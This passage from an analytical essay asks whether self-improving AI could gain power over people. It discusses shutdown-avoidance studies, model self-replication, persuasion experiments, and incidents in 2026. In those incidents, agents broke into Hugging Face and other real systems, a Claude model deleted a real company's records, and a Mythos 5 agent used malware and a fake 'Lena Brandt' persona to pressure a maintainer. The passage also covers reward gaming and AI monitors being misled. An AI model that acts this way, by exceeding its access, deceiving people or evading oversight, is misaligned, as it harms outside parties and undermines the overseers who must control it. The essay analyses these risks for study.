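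A 2026 study by Jakub Hościłowicz, *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how easily instructions change such behaviour. He gave models tasks that gave them chances to do things like avoid shutdown or copy themselves. One version of the open model Qwen3 did such things in about 82% of cases when a short added text encouraged them, and in about 3% when the text discouraged them. A tendency that depends this much on instructions is hardly a fixed drive. How reassuring that is depends on whether everyone who can write the instructions is careful.

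Other evidence comes from experiments in which models used blackmail to avoid being replaced, and from the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that groups of agents that go wrong may tend towards ambitious goals.

All of these studies tested models that companies had trained in the usual way, so they don't show whether self-improvement strengthens the tendencies. Self-improvement could strengthen them without any agent planning it. A loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents when it chooses parents. If interrupted runs scored badly, agents that happened to avoid interruption would leave more descendants, and the habit would spread. Researchers could check for this by giving every generation the same shutdown test, keeping the language model and the instructions fixed, and leaving the result out of the score.

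## What control of computers gives, and where it stops

An AI system that has learned to avoid interruption still needs a way to do it, which for a program usually means getting control of a computer. Suppose an AI agent plans the delivery rounds at a dairy. It runs on the office computer alongside the accounts program, but it can decide only the rounds. If it gets an administrator's password, it controls the computer and can read every file, alter the routes or lock the staff out. The dispatcher can still unplug the computer and read the addresses to the drivers over the phone. The agent has power over her only if controlling the computer lets it make her do what it wants, or decide what happens to her despite her efforts.

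Self-improvement could help the agent get the password, but it doesn't affect how much the dairy needs that computer or whether somebody keeps a paper list of customers.

### From a machine to the people who need it

Information is usually the first thing an intruder gets from a computer. Passwords are especially useful because they open other machines without anyone's help, though only until their owners change them. A stolen document can't be taken back, but it affects people only once the intruder uses it, for example to underbid a rival.

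Control of a computer may also give access to money if the user is logged in to a bank. Banks can freeze accounts and reverse some payments. Cryptocurrency payments are much harder to reverse, though an exchange can refuse to change the coins into ordinary money.

Unplugging a computer does less to stop an agent that has copied itself to other machines. If it has 100 copies elsewhere, unplugging the dairy's computer stops only one of 101. Let b be the average number of new copies that each copy sets up before somebody removes it. At b = 1.2, 100 copies lead to about 619 in the tenth round of copying. At b = 0.8, each round is smaller than the last, and the 100 copies produce about 400 more before they die out. If defenders learn to find copies twice as fast, each copy has half as long to spread, and b falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Self-improvement could raise b by making the agent better at breaking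 in or hiding, but repairing the flaw it relies on lowers b for every copy at once.

The copies also need computers that can run them. The Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988, reached several thousand computers partly because it was tiny. A leading language model needs expensive chips, and their owner may well notice that someone else is using them.

Finally, an intruder can interrupt a service that people depend on. In December 2015, intruders took over control computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. Recovery was harder for the shipping company Maersk after the malware NotPetya wiped much of its network in 2017. The only surviving copy of some essential records was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut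 had disconnected before the attack. With those records, staff reinstalled about 4,000 servers in ten days.

How much an intruder could demand depends on how quickly the owner can recover and how much work can continue without the computers. If an outage costs the dairy $50,000 a day and repairs would take 20 days, refusing a demand costs the owner $1 million. With a backup that takes two days to restore, refusing costs $100,000. If the drivers can also make half their deliveries from the paper list, it costs about $50,000. Together, the backup and the list reduce the intruder's bargaining power by 95%, although its skill is the same. Self-improvement could make a difference here, because a more capable intruder would probably attack the backups first, but it would have trouble reaching one that is kept offline.

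### Tests of copying and of network attacks

In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing the model on new machines and keeping it running there. It gave five models 86 tasks in 20 families. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 families. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves. They struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

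The institute concluded that these models didn't pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they could already do many of the steps involved and were improving quickly. Doing the steps in sequence is harder than doing them separately. A system that succeeds at each of 20 steps 80% of the time completes all 20 only about 1% of the time, unless it can notice a failure and try again. Newer models are much better at this, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what they could do.

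To test network attacks, the institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

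### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company that had defenders. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some usual safeguards to measure the abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

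Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved.

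The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked, which was an oddly small aim. Many had tasks that could not be done. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. The agents worked out what the flags were within hours, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

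Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The damage to customers seems to have been slight. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents opened customer content in only five datasets, which appeared to be related to the tests.

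Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When it disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 16, it still didn't know whose agents had carried it out.

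By then the attack was over. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running, including every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. Although the agents had captured another company's servers, they were still running as tests at OpenAI, and they stopped when the tests ended.

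Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same test. Staff traced the activity to its source and decided they didn't need to stop the run. On July 5 they found that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service, and they took the service offline. The tests resumed two days later.

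The alarm that finally led to a shutdown came on July 19, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Some came from a different model and were using keys that earlier agents had left behind. The next day OpenAI realized that its intruders were connected to Hugging Face's and stopped the tests. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding a whole cluster of machines. By July 25 the company had stopped all training and use of the research model.

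These agents controlled many machines, but it is hard to find a person they controlled. Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock because of them, but that work did not help the agents achieve their aim, and the agents had no reason to ask the staff for anything. For a few days, the agents did decide what happened to some private data against its owners' wishes, which is a small amount of power over people.

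The agents had much more power over one another. In its active periods, one coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board. Others looked for agents with little of their budget left and urged them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would teach the group something. Several did so and crashed. This is power by Dahl's measure, because the agents did what they otherwise would not have done.

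It also bears on Karnofsky's argument that many copies of a model could overpower people by acting together. Nobody had told these agents to cooperate on the test, but over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for some hours quickly joined the attack. This may be partly because they had been trained to work with other agents in different settings. They were also cooperating to pass a test, which is very different from planning together against their owner.

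OpenAI attributes the behaviour largely to training, which people at the company designed and ran. The research model had sometimes received rewards for copying an answer or for using parts of a computer it was not supposed to touch, and it used those parts more often as one training run went on. In preliminary tests, such break-ins fell to less than 1% of their earlier rate when OpenAI added the instructions and software that come with its coding product.

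So the models had not improved themselves in the strict sense, but the group did get better during the attack. Agents shared techniques, built tools for one another, and reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even one running for a long time. This resembles what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement, in which knowledge accumulates while the minds using it stay the same.

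The investigation has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model was itself under investigation, and it made errors, some of which the investigators caught late. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals.

A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", while one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. Both can be right, because the agent had no wish to harm anyone but still crossed into another company's systems to improve a test score. Agents with a more ambitious aim would presumably have done more with the same access.

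Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the American law against computer crime, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, whose author was convicted. Intent is one possible difference. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier's question also points to a practical advantage for the police, who can't arrest an agent but know where to find a company that can switch it off.

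### Other breaches in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems, and a later search found a fourth. The instructions for each test described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

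The most elaborate case involved Claude Mythos 5, which put a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to get into a security company's database. Along the way it needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried to find money to pay for a number, failed, and eventually found a free email service that would do. Identity checks had been one of the main obstacles for the models in *RepliBench* a year earlier, but here a check only delayed the model. The library's automatic security system removed the malicious program after about an hour.

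Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, even though it had recognized in its reasoning that the company was real. A research model broke into an unrelated organization's systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real, but when Anthropic reran the case from various points, the model usually continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abandon its task.

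Neither of the first two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. A victim can't disconnect an intruder it doesn't know about, so defences that work against a noisy attack by 700 agents may do nothing against a quiet one by a single agent.

Anthropic first described the breaches as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After more analysis, it withdrew part of this because it had taken Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation too much at face value. The model continued its attack even when researchers edited the record to make the simulation less plausible, and stopped only when given unmistakable evidence. But the company found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

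*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, reports a similar case in which a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. The institute found that the model hadn't escaped its test environment or caused real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

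As far as the accounts show, none of these agents used a captured machine to make a person do anything. Another agent did pressure a software maintainer in 2026, but it did so with words. The people whose records Opus 4.7 deleted did suffer a loss they had no chance to prevent. None of the explanations involves a model that had rewritten itself.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers some support for a different cause, training that rewards cheating. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. Anthropic concluded that such rewards can make a model willing to take a long series of harmful steps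 to complete a task.

Faster development may also have contributed indirectly. Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. If AI was partly responsible for that speed, then self-improvement in the loose sense helped bad training tasks get through, although it gave no model any new power over the company.

### Who could still stop whom

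The companies were able to stop their own models in 2026, though doing so delayed their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models the company intended to release. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It had found preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules, and much of the work on Astra remained on hold until it could move to more secure systems.

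Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests and, briefly, its internal ones. It also stopped some of the riskier training for several weeks. Earlier that year, in February, it threw away three days of training and restarted from an older version after seeing a model learn to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, during which it found problems in more than 10% of them.

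Neither company's account of its pauses mentions a model resisting. An AI system with power over its developers could presumably have prevented a pause, or at least made it hard for them to continue one. The pauses were burdensome for other reasons, mainly delayed research and the engineering work needed to make the systems safe. Governments could intervene too. PBS carried a report that Anthropic had disabled a new model after a security directive from the White House, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

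These pauses worked on models running on chips the companies owned or rented. Switching off those chips would not stop a copy running somewhere else, so the ability to pause a model depends largely on keeping its weights under the company's control. Anthropic says that no Claude model copied itself out in the first three breaches, and OpenAI locked away the weights of its research model after the attack.

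People also have to decide to stop a model in time. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An hour is short compared with the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face. But an alarm reached OpenAI's staff in June, almost two weeks before that attack began, and they let the agents continue. A faster alarm wouldn't have changed that decision, but the rule to pause unless staff can establish a false alarm might have.

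Stopping AI systems increasingly requires other AI systems. Hugging Face used an open model to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions by its intruders, because the commercial models it tried first refused to handle the attack data. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. But AI monitors can be misled by what they read. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 breach, those that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the breach, because that reasoning led them to treat the internet as a simulation.

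## Persuading and deceiving people

An AI system can mislead a person much as it can mislead an AI monitor, by giving them something to read. It can do this without a stolen password, as long as it can communicate with someone who can do what it can't. The agent that plans the dairy's rounds could tell the dispatcher that the paper list of customers is out of date and that she should throw it away. If she believed this, she would throw away the dairy's best protection against the agent.

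Persuasion is therefore the most direct way for a capable system to gain influence, and Bostrom's takeover scenario relies on it, where he calls it social manipulation. If persuasive skill rises steeply with a system's capability, self-improvement would give the system influence over people almost as a by-product. Being able to talk to people would matter less than it seems to if that skill rises slowly or depends on things that self-improvement doesn't supply.

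### The AI-box games

Before AI systems could hold a conversation, Yudkowsky tested with human players whether an AI could persuade someone to release it. In 2002 he played an AI confined to a computer, while someone else played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They typed to each other for at least two hours. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money, and the gatekeeper could win by refusing until time ran out. Yudkowsky won the first two games, against people who had been confident that no argument would persuade them. He later played three more for larger stakes, winning one and losing two.

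These games prove little. There were only five, the gatekeepers were volunteers, and Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so nobody else can tell what worked. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing dangerous would get out, so they risked much less by giving in than an engineer guarding a real system would. The results should make anyone who is certain they could never be talked into letting an AI out slightly less certain. But the persuader was human, so the games can't show what greater intelligence would add.

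### What makes a model more persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has since led much larger experiments with real models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

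The researchers could then estimate how many points each kind of change to a model was worth:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size, in place of an older one | 3.50 points |
| Training for persuasion, applied to open models | 2.32 points |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, in place of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 points |
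| Information about the person the model is talking to | 0.43 points |

Persuasiveness rises slowly with scale, by an estimated 1.59 points for each tenfold increase across all the models. Among models that the researchers had adapted for conversation in the same way, the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, it was 0.32 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, for example, were less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, though they were probably much larger.

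A rough calculation shows what this would mean for a system that improved only its general ability. Suppose that a self-improvement loop repeated the 700-fold gain in software efficiency of 2019 to 2026 on the same chips, and that better software is worth as much as more computation. That is about 2.85 tenfold gains, so the model's persuasive effect would rise by

2.85 × 1.59 ≈ 4.5 points.

A model that used to shift opinion by 10 points would then shift it by 14 or 15. A shift that large could decide a close referendum, but it is far too small to give the system complete control over what people do.

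This calculation extends a trend well beyond the models that produced it, and the experiment tested only single conversations. A more capable system might be better at something a nine-minute conversation can't show, such as winning someone's trust over several months. The calculation also leaves out changes made to a model after its initial training. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in this later training, which OpenAI presumably designed to make the model more useful, not more persuasive. If ordinary improvements can raise persuasion by 3.5 points as a side effect, a loop that keeps revising a model's training might also make the model more persuasive.

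A self-improving system could also train itself to persuade. Hackenburg's team made a model more persuasive by building a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the first model drafted at least 12 replies, the second model scored them, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

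But the scoring model had learned from 56,283 conversations with people who reported their opinions. A self-improvement loop can't generate such data by itself, because the data has to come from real people. A company with a popular chatbot has plenty of conversations, though its users seldom rate their beliefs before and after them. The small model's success also means that other people can get much of this skill cheaply, without a self-improving system or a large laboratory.

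Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking software, which the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was prompted to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

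The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was. A model that makes more of these claims apparently gets more of them wrong, so it can mislead people on a large scale without any plan to deceive them.

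### Debaters and canvassers

A system that is only slightly more persuasive than its predecessor may still be more persuasive than any person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with several groups of people in 18,978 typed conversations. The control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The table shows how far each human group shifted opinion and how many points further the AI models shifted it:

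| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research each, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

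In a second study, 43 of the debaters came back after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any moment in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which may have been chance, and the AI's was still about four points higher.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it sent 294-word replies almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With the limits in place, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

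So the models' advantage over experts seems to come mostly from producing text quickly, which every chatbot could do from the start. Self-improvement isn't necessary for this advantage and may not be able to add much to it. Six or seven AI messages of 294 words each come to about 1,900 words, which take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That is already more than half of a typical 14-minute conversation. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. Tripling the number again would mean about 110 claims, or nearly eight a minute, and hardly anyone could take them in.

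A more intelligent system might instead choose better claims. Researchers could test this by holding each new generation of models to the debaters' length and speed and checking whether it starts to win. Under those limits, the 2026 models tied with world champion debaters, which is already a strong result.

The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How much they suspected a partner of lying or making things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. If people can't filter out errors, the accuracy of what a persuasive system tells them depends on whoever trains and instructs it.

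Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Participants gave about 7 pence more than the control group after talking with a canvasser and about 21 pence more after talking with Claude Opus 4.6.

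That is a threefold difference, but the set-up suited the AI. Canvassers normally work face to face, where a smile or an awkward silence can help them, and here they had to type. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the canvassers couldn't paste in prepared answers. The canvassers and listeners were strangers, whereas people often take advice from a friend or a doctor they know. The listeners had volunteered for paid surveys, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy. The researchers also didn't test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

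### From an opinion to an act

A 13-point shift on a questionnaire is weak evidence of power. The respondent may change back within a week, may never act on the new opinion, and may refuse the AI's next request.

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with the people who had talked with the debaters, the canvassers and the AI models five to ten months earlier. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

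Some beliefs stay changed for longer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Perhaps the effect of learning that a particular story is false lasts longer than the effect of hearing a good case for a policy.

A system can also keep talking. Suppose that every conversation adds 10 points, that 40% of the total effect is left after a month, and that the system talks with the same person monthly. The effect just after each conversation then settles at

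10/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points,

and falls to about 6.7 before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is probably generous. Even so, the influence fades within months if the person stops replying.

Changing what people think also differs from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The experiments involved 14,779 people, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes. Talking with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

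By Dahl's measure, a rise of 19.7 percentage points is a power of about 0.2 over the decision to sign, which is a lot for seven minutes of typing. However, the models mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause and hadn't yet acted. They changed opinions mainly among people who didn't support it, and won over some opponents, but were much less effective at getting opponents to act.

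The researchers also compared 15 combinations of model and prompt, and found no correlation between how far each changed opinions and how many signatures it gained. A comparison this small could miss a modest link, but a second experiment with eight strategies gave a similar result. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most and gained the fewest signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for the strategy that gained the most.

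This casts some doubt on the idea that a smarter system would get more of what it wants from people. The skill researchers have measured most, changing opinions through argument, may not be the one that gets people to act. The differences between strategies were also small enough that Hackenburg and colleagues, who had paid people to take part in their survey, think the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all.

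Signing a petition has almost no consequences for the signer. People do take much more consequential actions, but usually because they are wrong about the facts, not because they heard a brilliant argument. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be his colleagues, including the chief financial officer. Criminals had generated all of them with AI. The criminals only had to deceive the employee about who was asking, because the company had already given the real officer authority that the employee would have been right to obey.

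Continued obedience differs even more from a change of opinion. These experiments ended after one session, so they don't show whether anyone would keep doing what a model asked. People who obey for years generally have a reason besides the latest argument, such as wages, fear of blackmail or, with some chatbots, emotional attachment.

Outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, tested this with written arguments. When people read equally strong arguments for opposite positions, the effects largely cancelled out. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people read the weak one more often. Real campaigns seem to face the same difficulty. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated in 2018, from 49 field experiments, that campaign contact and advertising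 had on average no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections.

AI might be more persuasive than a leaflet, but rivals can use AI too. If two systems argue opposite sides to the same person and their effects subtract, the net effect is the difference between them. On the 2025 trend, a system with ten times its rival's computation would have a net effect of 1.59 points. A self-improving system would have much more influence over people who heard only from it, but it would first have to control what else they hear, which it can't do by argument alone.

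### An agent with false identities

In the experiments, people had told the models whom to persuade and what to persuade them of, but in July 2026 an AI agent chose its own target during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was testing seven models' hacking skills on simulated networks. It had given them live internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to measure their full abilities.

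AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of these tests. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they weren't independent.

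According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), that effort began when the agent noticed an internet domain in its test environment's records and found that a real software developer's email address used the same domain. It wrongly concluded that infecting his free network-scanning program would get it into the simulated network, so it hid malware in a change it proposed to the program. Anyone can propose changes on GitHub, the site that hosted the program, but the program's maintainer has to accept them.

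Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the malware and posted a warning. The agent argued back, edited its proposal to look harmless, and claimed to have left the suspicious code in by accident after private testing. It also opened a second account as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, who said she had reviewed the change and who pressed the maintainer to accept it. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" himself (*AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*). He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked his reasoning with Anthropic's Claude, and stood by his warning, and the maintainer refused the code.

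The agent also emailed malicious files to developers and hid instructions for one developer's AI coding assistant in a message. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, stopped all the runs within an hour and found no real-world harm. Scientific American reports that the institute called the incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

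Unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, this agent sought something from a particular person and tried to influence both him and a bystander to get it. But the maintainer did only what he would have done anyway, so by Dahl's measure the agent had no power over his decision. It had a little power over Demir, who spent part of his summer arguing with it.

People created several of the conditions for this behaviour. AISI had opened the internet connection and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, its staff had also supplied the instructions for an easier test, which made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI doesn't think the wrong instructions fully explain the behaviour, since an agent sometimes acted the same way with the correct ones. Its staff can't yet say when the agent understood that the people were real, and the agent's written reasoning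 contains evidence both that it knew and that it didn't.

Mythos 5 hadn't improved itself between runs, and it was trying to finish a test. Greater ability probably mattered, because keeping up two false identities through a public argument takes skill. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough. But five of the seven models did nothing similar, and we can't tell from the runs how much of the difference came from ability and how much from training.

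Two months earlier, another agent had got an incorrect fix accepted without using a false identity. Williamson (2026) complained to developers of the Linux operating system Fedora about an AI agent working through a contributor's account. It had closed bug reports that it had no authority to close and had submitted incorrect fixes. When a maintainer of Fedora's installer objected to one of these fixes, the agent kept replying with new justifications until, in Williamson's words, they "overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". The technology site It's FOSS reports that the team later reversed the change, but two related changes had already gone out in a release.

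This agent had power by Dahl's measure, since the maintainer accepted a change that he had been resisting. It seems to have won by volume, much as the models beat the debaters. Nothing suggests that it was unusually intelligent, and its repair was wrong.

Demir could settle the question by running the code, without having to judge who argued better. A maintainer who accepts only changes that have passed such a test is fairly safe from a persuasive agent, unless the agent can also fool the test. Many other decisions, such as whether to agree to a merger or a ceasefire, can't be tested in an isolated environment first, so the people making them have to rely much more on whom they trust.

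## Paying people and threatening them

People who don't trust or agree with an AI system may still do what it wants, because it pays them or because they fear what it will do if they refuse. The agent that plans the dairy's rounds could offer a driver $200 to lose the paper list of customers. It would need the money and a way to hand it over, but it wouldn't have to win an argument with the driver.

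### What an agent needs in order to hire someone

Hiring takes money, an account to pay from, someone willing to make a deal, and a way to check the work. A capable agent might earn the money, receive it as a gift, or steal it by hacking. Keeping it in a bank is harder, because banks must verify their customers' identities, and a customer must be a person or a registered organization. A cryptocurrency wallet requires no identification. Whoever has the secret key can spend the coins, and a program can store a key as easily as a person can.

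Contracts are a bigger obstacle. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI system that hires people isn't a legal person under any legal system. Such a system can't own property or be a party to a contract in its own name. In the United States, it can still form a contract, but the contract binds the person or company that uses it. A worker hired through the system therefore has a claim against that person or company. If no one is using the system, it could still pay in cryptocurrency, but the worker would have no one to sue for unpaid wages.

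The law professor Shawn Bayern described a possible loophole in 2014. Someone could set up a limited liability company, write into its rules that it must do whatever a program decides, and then resign as its last member. The program would in effect control the company. But many American states dissolve a company that has gone 90 days without a member.

Greater intelligence wouldn't make a program a legal person. It might help the program find someone willing to sign for it, much as criminals use front men to open accounts. The program would then depend on that person, who could take the money.

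### An AI shopkeeper

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under the name Claudius, the model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message.

The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

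Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now keep customer records and always see what it had paid for an item. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The models, tools and instructions all changed, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from greater ability. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

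People still manipulated Claudius easily. A second agent, acting as chief executive, refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, though not all of these involved tricks. In a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed his choice, and Claudius ended up announcing that a colleague called Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to reverse this. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had their own machine, used forged board papers to make it give away its stock.

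This weakness may be shrinking. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that a newer Andon Labs agent rejected a forged letter from Fortune's journalists, although it lost track of several orders when dozens arrived at once.

Claudius had no means of making payments, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. When it tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, a colleague told it that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. A more capable model might have known the minimum wage, but it still would have had no authority to hire anyone.

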